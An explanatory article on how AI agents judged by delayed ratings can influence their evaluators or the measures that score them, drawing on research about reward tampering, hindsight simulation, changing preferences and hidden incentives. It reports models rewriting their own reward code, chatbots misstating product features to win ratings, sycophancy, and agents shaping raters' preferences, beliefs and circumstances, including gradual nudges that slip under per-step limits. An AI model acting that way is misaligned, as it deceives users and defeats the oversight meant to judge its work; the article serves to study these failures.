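# How an AI agent can influence the people and measures that judge it later

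## Why judge an AI's work later, and what does the wait leave open?

Delayed evaluation means scoring an AI system's action after its consequences have had time to appear. More commonly, people give a rating right away, after a single reply or at the end of a conversation, and developers train chatbots on large numbers of these ratings. Such ratings record only how advice sounded, and advice that sounds good can turn out badly. Waiting for the outcome addresses this problem, but it also gives the system time to influence the person who will give the rating or the measurement that will represent the outcome. A higher score may then reflect that influence instead of better work.

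### Agents, rewards and human ratings

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error using a numerical score, called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward over time. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use a small grid world as their running example in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a board, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

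No one has a formula of that kind for good advice, so developers of language models estimate one from human judgements. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that predicts those choices, usually on the assumption that a person prefers output A to output B with probability

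$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_A - R_B)\big).$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards of the two outputs by the person's own standards, $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 2 in A's favour, the person picks A about 88% of the time. In the last step, developers train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

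*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as a default part of training language models and identifies two strong assumptions behind it, that raters recognise good performance and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. When human labels are too slow to collect, developers have another language model compare outputs instead. These AI judges tend to be more consistent than people, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), but the model in training can inherit and amplify their biases.

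### Tampering with the reward

The reward an agent receives can differ from the reward its designers intended, often because they chose a poor score. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, describes a boat-racing program that circled the checkpoints endlessly instead of finishing the course. Everitt and colleagues distinguish such gaming from reward tampering, in which the agent influences the process that produces the reward.

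An agent could reach several parts of that process. One is the reward function, the program that converts information about the world into a score. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Another part is the feedback that trains or corrects the reward function. In a second version of the grid world, the reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, a user corrects it when the agent walks past, and two tiles on the board change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. The policy with the highest reward uses the tiles so that both are rewarded, then collects both. An agent can also alter the information that reaches the reward function. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

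Designers hope that the reward function will match the intended task as long as certain conditions hold, for instance that the agent leaves the source code and the user's corrections alone. Under this definition of tampering, an agent tampers when it makes one of those conditions fail. The definition is hard to apply to human raters because an assistant has to influence people to be useful, so the line between help and tampering depends on which conditions someone has thought to specify.

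Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for a model that alters its own training process, and compares it to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. In its experiment, a model trained on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating rewrote its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. The set-up was artificial and the behaviour was rare, but an assistant doesn't need access to code to influence a human rater, and it has the means to do so in every conversation.

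### Ratings that rest on a prediction

Foresight feedback is a rating that depends on a guess about consequences that haven't happened yet, such as when a person rates advice at the end of a conversation. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it. None does, and hearing this would disappoint the customer. If the chatbot says that two of them do, the customer will be pleased and will give the rating before the television arrives. Pleasing replies earn more reward, so training makes them more frequent, even if no one intends the deception.

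Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once someone optimises for it. The chatbot invents or exaggerates good aspects and plays down bad ones, which they call positive illusion. *Position* (2026), an argument for training language models towards users' well-being, also gives a commercial reason for relying on single-session comparisons, which are cheap to collect and easy to optimise. Companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and would find it hard to turn them into a training signal.

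The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it four days later, after the model, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, endorsed harmful and delusional statements. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

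In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to find out whether people revise their ratings of advice after acting on it. The extension asked people for a rating after a chatbot conversation and again when a related email arrived in their inbox. Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of them. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 pairs and fell in 20 of them. One participant had passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with full confidence, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

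The direction of the results fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. Eight people gave all the ratings, more than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, and only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). Even with the matching email, the advice may not have led to anything yet.

### Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation

A natural response is to collect hindsight feedback, a rating from someone who has already seen how things turned out. Exposing people to real consequences to get training data is slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the person would do after the conversation and what would result. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

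The definitions show exactly what changes. The conversation ends at step $k$, and the person then acts in the world for $N$ further steps. The person's utility is the discounted sum of rewards over that second phase,

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ the person's action, $\theta$ the person's preferences, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Write $EU(s, z; \theta)$ for the utility to expect from world state $s$ when the person leaves the conversation in state of mind $z$. Then

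$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}(\cdot \mid z^{W})}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big].$$

The two expressions differ only in where the world state comes from. In the foresight value it comes from $b$, the person's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot has had a chance to shape. In the hindsight value it comes from $P^{W}$, the beliefs of a separate world model. Developers can keep that model's internal state $z^{W}$ free of the chatbot's influence by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The person's state of mind still appears in both expressions, as it should, because what the chatbot said affects what the person buys, though it should not affect whether a given television has 8K resolution.

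A theorem backs this up for an evaluator who follows the probabilistic choice rule given earlier. With $N$ steps of hindsight, the evaluator's choice probabilities come close to those of an ideal judge who sees the entire future. The gap in estimated reward is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1 - \gamma},$$

with $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1. With no hindsight the bound is 18, too loose to be of any use. With fifty steps it is about 0.09.

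Liang and colleagues built three simulated advice tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had the full table of features, with some entries marked as unspecified, and the customer had to ask about them. Each customer required one particular feature. Utility ranged from −1 to 1. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option without the required feature scored −1. Choosing an option with it scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who spent $1,807 on a television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,475 scored 0.82.

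The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes, and judged which of two shops had given the better service. For some chatbots, it judged right after the conversation. For others, it first received either limited information about the outcome (partial hindsight) or full information (oracle hindsight).

On the shopping task, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility. Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. Most of the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18; with oracle hindsight, they were 0.31 and 0.24. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the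 restaurant and course tasks. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own model supplied the simulated outcomes, so the simulation did not need to be very good.

Researchers tested whether the result from simulated customers also holds for human ones in a study with 200 people. They gave each participant a shopping requirement and randomly assigned them to a version of Llama-3-8B trained either on immediate feedback or with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

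| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the ratings given before the outcome would have seen nearly identical scores for the two chatbots, with slightly higher ones for the chatbot that left its customers worse off. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Liang and colleagues also report that the rate of hallucination (false statements by the chatbot) across the study's ten scenarios was 80% after training on immediate feedback and 0% after training with hindsight.

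This study is good evidence that foresight feedback causes harm and that showing evaluators the outcome repairs much of it. The differences are large, and the two chatbots differed only in the feedback that trained them. The study is much weaker evidence about waiting, because nobody in it waited, and the median participant finished in just under five minutes. The researchers assigned participants their preferences, and the "outcome" was a line of accurate text about a purchase no one had made.

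In one simulation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight presented the $950 model as the only one that qualified, and the customer bought it. The hindsight in this condition covered only the item the customer chose, so the feedback did not reveal the omission. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices.

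### What changes when the wait is real

The theorem bounds only the error that comes from consequences arriving after the rating. The set-up rules out two other possible errors by assuming that the person's preferences $\theta$ stay fixed and that, once the person has chosen an action, the simulated outcome shown to the evaluator does not depend on what the agent said. The January 2025 version also assumes outright that the person can accurately estimate all the rewards received so far.

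In a simulation these assumptions are close to harmless, since the developers control the world model and the simulated customer has no time to change, but they may not hold during a real delay. The earliest abstract of *RLHS* nevertheless attributed the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback". The version that Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 attributes it to showing evaluators what happened downstream, which is more accurate. The difference matters because several current proposals involve real time and real users. For example, OpenAI plans to weight long-term satisfaction, and Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, propose tracking users with psychological scales over months and feeding the results into training.

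Fixed preferences can fail like this:

1. A customer wants 8K resolution. The shop's assistant recommends a 4K television, and the customer buys it. By the preference the customer arrived with, the purchase is worth −1.
2. Over the next six weeks the same assistant helps with the set-up, suggests films, and mentions now and then that hardly anything is available in 8K.
3. The customer stops caring about 8K.
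4. The request for a rating arrives, and the customer gives five out of five.

The television stays the same while $\theta$ changes, partly because of the agent's own output, yet training credits the agent with a success. A final-reward objective, which scores a whole course of events by the preferences a person holds at the end of it, builds this result into the goal. Such cases are hard to classify because the assistant's remarks may well have been true, and the customer may be glad of them. This kind of drift is plausible, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which conversations with language models changed people's opinions on matters they valued and shifted their goals.

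A later judgment is also not independent of the agent if the agent's earlier words shape how the evaluator interprets the evidence. In RLHS, a table records whether the television has 8K, and the evaluator gets the answer from a source that has not read the conversation. A real customer has no such source. If the picture looks soft, but the assistant said at the time of sale that broadcasts look soft on any large screen, the customer may blame the broadcaster, never check the specification, and rate the purchase well.

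An AI agent can influence memory in the same way. Six weeks later, the customer may not remember asking for 8K, especially if the assistant's order summaries mention only a large, sharp screen. Participants in the browser study could reassess a conversation only as far as they could reconstruct it, and the extension helped by showing the original exchange next to the second rating form. One participant told Gebreegziabher and colleagues that the repeated questions had made the chatbot's habit of affirming everything more noticeable. This was a healthy change, but it meant that the rating procedure itself had changed the rater.

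The assumption is even less likely to hold when the agent can act as well as talk. If the assistant also handles deliveries and has arranged for the packaging to be thrown away, returning the set becomes a nuisance, and the customer is rating something they will have to live with. Or the developer might count returns instead of asking the customer, while the assistant is the one that logs them.

A longer wait shrinks the error that the theorem bounds, because fewer consequences fall outside the window. But each extra step also gives the agent another chance to influence the people and measures that judge it, and no similar bound exists for the error this causes. A developer choosing the length of the wait is therefore trading one error against the other.

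Liang and colleagues defend hindsight feedback by arguing that people are less uncertain about outcomes they have lived through than about outcomes they must predict, and are therefore harder to sway. This is convincing for a television's resolution, which anyone can look up. It is less convincing for advice about a career or a friendship, because the person never sees how the other choice would have gone and must guess at it to rate the advice, even years later. Foresight feedback is vulnerable because it also relies on a guess.

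### Four routes to a later score

The later evaluator is the person or model that gives the delayed rating, in whatever state it is in by then. Evaluator shaping means changing that state in a way that changes the score. The outcome indicator is the reading, record or survey answer used to represent the outcome when computing the score. Indicator tampering means changing the indicator without the change in the world that it is meant to measure. The agent need not intend either. Evaluator shaping can work through preferences, through beliefs and memories, or through circumstances, and indicator tampering is a fourth route.

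- Preferences: the agent changes what the person wants, so that the same outcome pleases more. A meal-kit company sweetens its recipes a little each month, and by spring its customers give the sweetest dishes top marks.
- Beliefs and memories: the agent changes what the person thinks happened, or what they remember asking for. A roofer tells the owners that every new roof leaks in its first winter, and they write a kind review with a bucket in the hall.
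- Circumstances: the agent changes the position from which the person judges. A letting agent asks tenants for a review while still holding their deposit.
- The outcome indicator: the agent changes the reading and leaves the outcome alone. A caretaker warms the thermostat with one hand, and the log shows a heated building while the flats stay cold.

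## When does an agent gain by changing the person who will judge it?

Changing a judge usually has drawbacks for an agent. An assistant that uses its messages to talk a customer out of wanting 8K has fewer left for finding a better television, and the customer may notice and give it a lower score. The agent gains, meaning it earns more reward in training, only if the changed judge's higher score outweighs these drawbacks. Whether it does depends mostly on which version of the person gives the score and on how long the change lasts.

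### A decision process in which the judge can change

The standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and one fixed reward function. A fixed reward function leaves no room for a judge who changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore extend the model to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which is the tuple

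$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

As before, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent can take. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which is the score a person in that state would give to action $a_t$ when it takes the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ covers the world and the person together, so one action can change either or both.

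In the equations for hindsight simulation, $\theta$ stood only for preferences. Here it includes anything inside the person that affects their evaluation, such as beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to separate changes in belief from changes in what someone wants, but existing methods for learning rewards from people mix the two. If someone clicks on a misleading headline, these methods treat the click as evidence that the person likes misleading headlines. The broad definition suits delayed evaluation because a customer who has forgotten asking for 8K and a customer who no longer wants it may both give five stars. Indicator tampering, such as a caretaker warming a thermostat, changes the world but not the tenants' judgement.

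Carroll and colleagues argue that someone still has to decide which version of the person scores each event, even if the person's mind is treated as part of the world and a single reward function takes it as an input. The obvious way to write that function uses the person as they are at the moment of the event, which assumes without argument that this is the right version.

People also change when no AI is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants' moral judgements shifted gradually over several sessions, and models of their choices used fewer features of each case by the end. An agent's influence therefore needs to be compared with the inaction baseline, which is the way the person would have changed had the system done nothing.

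Formally, let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy that always takes a "do nothing" action, and let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the person's sequence of cognitive states over $H$ steps. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every policy that maximises it influences that person. If even one of those policies leaves the person's development alone, there is no such incentive. The influence doesn't have to be harmful or intended. A tutor whose pupil comes to love Portuguese poetry has influenced the pupil, and a system can influence people purely as a side effect of doing something else. Some earlier definitions excluded side effects.

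In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as doing nothing. Take the customer who stopped caring about 8K after six weeks with the shop's assistant. Compared with buyers who never used an assistant, the assistant has influenced that preference if those buyers go on wanting 8K, but not if they lose interest just as fast. But perhaps the right comparison is an assistant that helps with the set-up and never mentions resolution, or a human salesperson who mentions it more often. Carroll and colleagues concede that the choice can be somewhat arbitrary. In an example about clickbait, they count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default.

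### Scores along the way and a score at the end

A person with several reward functions can score the same six weeks in several ways, and the developer has to pick one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for doing so, two of which correspond closely to ways of collecting ratings. Under real-time reward, the person scores each step as they are at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

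Recommender systems that learn from clicks work roughly like this, since a click is a verdict given on the spot. Under the final-reward objective, the person as they are at the end scores everything:

$$U_{\text{FR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The two formulas differ only in the subscript on $R$. A single delayed rating resembles the second because the person gives it in state $\theta_H$, so their opinion from week one counts only if they still hold it. Carroll and colleagues describe the same structure in a chat that ends with one thumbs-up or thumbs-down for the whole conversation. If every conversation lasts $H$ turns, a reward model fitted to those labels learns to predict the person's verdict at turn $H$, and training against it comes close to maximising final reward. Moving the label from the end of the chat to six weeks later makes $H$ larger, but the person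 still scores everything from their final state.

The match is approximate, and it requires a record of the interaction rich enough to infer the person's cognitive state, people who react alike when they are in the same state, and training that covers the range of people the system will meet. Without these conditions, the learned reward blends judgements from different people at different moments. Carroll and colleagues expect such a blend to create incentives to influence people too, but ones that are harder to analyse. A real customer also gives a single rating from memory, which the agent may have changed, rather than adding up a score for each of forty days.

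In Carroll and colleagues' main example, at each step an AI system either shows a man called Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without them turns him back. In his original state, he rates being shown the theories −100 and being left alone 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them +100 and being left alone −100.

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracies at every step. Under real-time reward, the original Bob scores the first showing at −100, and the changed Bob scores each later one at +100. The total over $H$ steps is $-100 + 100(H-1)$, compared with $10H$ for leaving him alone. Under final reward, the changed Bob also scores the first showing at +100, so the total is $100H$.

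| Steps | Leave Bob alone (either objective) | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | 400 |

The agent gains by influencing Bob from the third step under real-time reward, which sums his scores as they arrive, and from the first step under final reward, which uses a single score at the end. Under real-time reward, the agent gets a low score once for overriding what Bob originally wanted, so it gains overall only if the horizon is long enough to make up the loss. Final reward has no such penalty, because Bob has changed by the time he gives his score and no longer objects. In this respect a delayed rating is worse than a running total of immediate ones, whatever it gains by letting the consequences show.

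A defender of real-time reward could argue that if Bob's scores are accurate, he gains more from the conspiracies than he lost on the first day, so perhaps the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding the scores of two different selves as if both used the same scale, which philosophers have long disputed. Letting the original Bob object more strongly as the horizon grows, with scores of −1,000 or −10,000, doesn't help, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep doing this without limit.

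The scale problem also arises when the original and changed selves prefer the same thing. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone, by the same margin. An agent that maximises real-time reward will still influence the person at every step except the last, because the changed person scores both options higher.

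With the same numbers, an agent trained on final reward does best to influence the person last, because a step of inaction returns them to their original state. Over three steps, the best policy leaves the person alone twice and influences them just before the rating, for a total of 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. Never influencing them would earn 15. An agent trained this way could give good service for nearly the whole period and still do something in the final hour to put the customer in a generous mood, so ratings that look honest for most of a trial would not rule out this kind of influence.

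### What a longer horizon does

The optimisation horizon is how many future steps of reward a learner's training takes into account. Training can credit today's advice for a rating that arrives in sixty days only if the horizon extends at least that far, so a longer wait for the rating generally means a longer horizon.

A system's horizon can be longer than it appears. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, picking the one predicted to lead to the longest session, so it appeared to have a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system, collecting the results and retraining the predictor on them amounts to a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough and the environment is stable, this method converges on the policy that a long-horizon learner would find. A developer who uses sixty-day ratings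 as labels for single replies may also produce a long-horizon policy.

Researchers had disagreed about whether long horizons increase or reduce an agent's incentive to influence people. Some advised keeping horizons short, while others pointed to influence that benefits the agent within a single step, or to cases in which a longer horizon removed the incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects, any of which may apply to a given kind of influence.

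A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Explaining a difficult idea to someone takes many steps, and so does wearing down a preference. The remarks that led the customer to stop wanting 8K, for example, took six weeks. If changing the person takes $N$ steps, a learner with a horizon shorter than $N$ can't carry out the plan in training, so the plan never earns a reward.

Influence also has longer to pay off. The agent bears the cost early and collects the better scores later, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this to a class of simple cases. The person has just two cognitive states, the original $\theta_0$ and the changed $\theta_\Delta$. Nothing happens by chance. The only way to $\theta_\Delta$ is an influence action that the agent can take in one particular state of the world, and there is no way back. Write $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ for the average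 real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the very long run, starting from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. This is the total reward divided by the number of steps, in the limit as that number grows without end. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s'_\Delta$ the state just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon > 0$,

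$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon.$$

Real-time reward gives an agent with a long enough horizon an incentive to influence a person if it can keep the changed person happier, on average, than it could ever keep the original person. Making the change then maximises the agent's score.

The proof relies on the fact that any one-time loss averages out to zero over an infinite future. Reaching the influence action takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed number of points. After that, the influencing policy gains on average more than $\epsilon$ extra points per step compared with any policy that leaves the person alone, so its gains eventually exceed that loss. If changing the person loses 1,000 points and the changed person gives one more point per step, the agent comes out ahead after about 1,000 steps. A larger initial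 loss would only delay this.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who goes back to his old self when the system stops. His case rests on the arithmetic above. The theorem also excludes shifts that fade with time, changes that happen by chance, and people with more than two cognitive states. It concerns sums of real-time reward, so it doesn't directly apply to a single rating at the end. It doesn't specify how long "long enough" is, which could be three steps or three million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a developer can't take it as a sign of safety when the condition isn't met.

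A longer horizon can also make the score include later harm, as clickbait shows most clearly. A misleading headline gets an immediate click, but the reader then trusts the recommendations less, and later ones score lower. A system with a one-step horizon counts only the click, so it always chooses clickbait. Over a longer horizon, the score also reflects the lost trust, and ordinary news does better. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded.

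Final reward also favors ordinary news in this example, because clickbait would have made the reader less trusting by the time they gave the score. Delaying the score works as intended when bad service makes the judge harsher. Real-time reward over a fixed number of steps favors clickbait again on the last step, when there is no future trust to lose. A developer who adds up clicks until a known closing date should therefore expect some clickbait just before that date.

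Recent recommender research gives this effect limited support. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained on reward over a whole session. It retrieved items with the worst long-term value less often than a system trained to predict the user's next item did. But a simpler system, trained only on examples with positive feedback, also retrieved them less often. The improvement may therefore have come less from the long horizon than from the choice of which examples to imitate.

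A longer horizon can remove one form of influence and make another worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the longer horizon also lets it learn to make users addicted. The incentive to bring people back is present in current work. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a retention objective for Pins, the posts on Pinterest, based on what users go on to click, save or download later. In one version, the reward is zero if the user never enters what the paper calls a "rabbit hole". An objective like this penalises a Pin that drives people away, but it can also reward one that gets them into the habit of scrolling, even if they later regret it.

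There is also no general horizon length at which influencing the person stops benefiting the agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them earns −10 on each of the first two steps and 9 on the third, and the reward then falls by 1 each step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 points and inaction 5. Over six, influence is ahead by 10 to 6. It stays ahead up to fifteen steps, where the totals are 19 and 15, but falls behind at sixteen, by 15 to 16. A developer who tested this system at five steps and at twenty would find no incentive to influence the person at either length, and could easily assume there was none in between.

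### One push or daily nudges

These examples give the agent an action at every step, so a longer horizon always means more contact with the person. But evaluation can also be delayed without further contact. A roofer may finish the job and leave two months before the customer is asked for a review, while an assistant on someone's phone may talk to them every day until the request arrives. The same wait can affect the incentive very differently in these two cases, because only the assistant has more chances to influence the person during it.

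An invented example shows how. Suppose honest help earns a rating of 6 on the day of evaluation. A worse service earns 3, plus whatever shift in the judge survives until then, so the shift has to exceed 3 points to pay. It has a half-life of 90 days, meaning that half of it is gone after 90 days and half of the remainder after another 90. One agent makes a single push worth 4 points at the start and has no further contact. Another nudges the person by 0.1 points every day, including the day of the rating. After $t$ days the surviving shifts are

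$$\text{push: } 4 \times 2^{-t/90}, \qquad \text{nudges: } \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} 0.1 \times 2^{-i/90}.$$

| Rating on | Shift left from one push | Rating after one push | Shift built up by nudges | Rating after nudges | Rating for honest help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 3.17 | 6.17 | 2.69 | 5.69 | 6 |
| Day 60 | 2.52 | 5.52 | 4.82 | 7.82 | 6 |

An agent judged on day 30 gains from the single push but not from the nudges, and on day 60 the reverse is true. The effect of delay therefore depends on whether contact continues. If the agent has left, its influence wears off, and the agent no longer gains from the push after day 37. If the agent stays, its influence builds up, and the agent starts to gain from the nudges on day 34. A developer who tested a sixty-day delay on one-off consultations would find that it removed the incentive to influence the judge, but would be wrong to rely on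 the same delay for an assistant that people use daily.

The second pattern appears only if contact continues. If the nudging agent stopped on day 30, its 2.69-point shift would fade to 2.13 by day 60, and honest help would still gain the agent more. After sixty days of nudging, the shift would take another 62 days without contact to fall back below 3.

The half-life matters as much as the delay. A larger shift loses more each day, so the total effect of daily nudges eventually levels off. With a half-life of 90 days, it levels off at about 13 points, far more than the agent needs. With a half-life of 20 days, it levels off just below 3, so the agent never gains from nudges of this size, however long the developer waits. Different changes presumably fade at very different rates. A good mood may be gone by the evening, while a mistaken belief about a warranty can last until someone checks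 the terms.

The example also assumes that the worse service keeps earning 3, but part of the reason for waiting is to let faults show, which hurts the nudging agent. If by day 60 the person had seen enough faults to rate the service only 1 without the nudges, sixty days of nudging would bring the rating to 5.82, slightly less than honest help. When an agent is in constant contact with the person, a longer delay helps only if faults show faster than the agent's influence builds. That is plausible for a leaking roof, but much less so for advice whose failures the person may never notice.

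Gradual influence is also easy to miss if a developer watches only for sudden changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, one for each step and one for the whole period. A daily limit of 0.5 points would block the push of 4 but allow every nudge. The sixty nudges add up to 6 points before any fading, so only the limit on the whole period could stop them.

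## Will a learning system find these routes without being told to look?

An agent may never change its judge, even when doing so would raise its score, because training may not produce the highest-scoring policy. For example, under real-time reward, a learner whose training counts only the current step's reward would not show Bob conspiracy theories, even if showing them would greatly increase its later reward. Whether an agent influences people therefore depends on both how developers score it and how they train it.

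### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon. Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learning system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. For instance, a recommender that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by getting better at predicting or, through ADS, by making its readers more predictable. Evaluator shaping is a form of ADS whenever the agent learns from the later ratings. ADS is sometimes welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own future data by preventing them.

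Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. They call it *revealed* to a particular learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

For example, the shop's assistant has an incentive to change customers' minds about 8K if those who stop caring about it give higher ratings. Training that ends at the sale doesn't reveal this incentive. Training on ratings from day 60 may reveal it, but the assistant may still not pursue it, perhaps because too few customers answer the survey for a pattern to emerge.

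A developer who sees no bad behaviour can't easily tell which of these situations applies. More training doesn't reveal a hidden incentive, but it may lead a learner to pursue one that is already revealed. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

Hiding an incentive to change people is also different from rewarding a system for keeping them as they are, which would give it a reason to shield them from good arguments. If the incentive is only hidden, people remain free to change their minds, although the system may still influence them by accident.

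### A prediction test with a way to cheat

In the supervised learning test, a program predicts two numbers at every step and has no input to go on. Both numbers are random with an average of zero:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ s\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 1).$$

$\mathcal{N}(m, v)$ is the bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a measure of its spread. If the program's prediction $\hat y_2$ is above 0.5, the switch $s$ is 0 on the next step and $y_1$ will be exactly zero. Otherwise $s = 1$, and $y_1$ varies as usual.

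At each step, the program loses points equal to the squared distance between each prediction and its target. For the current step, the best prediction is zero for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. A prediction of $p$ for $y_2$ has an expected squared error of $1 + p^2$, so predicting just over 0.5 raises that error from 1 to about 1.25. But it also lets the program predict $y_1$ perfectly on the next step, which reduces the expected loss there by $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, a program that always predicts zero loses an average of 2 points per step, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$ loses about 1.25 once the switch is off. The second program improves its score by making its own task easier, which Krueger and colleagues count as failing the test.

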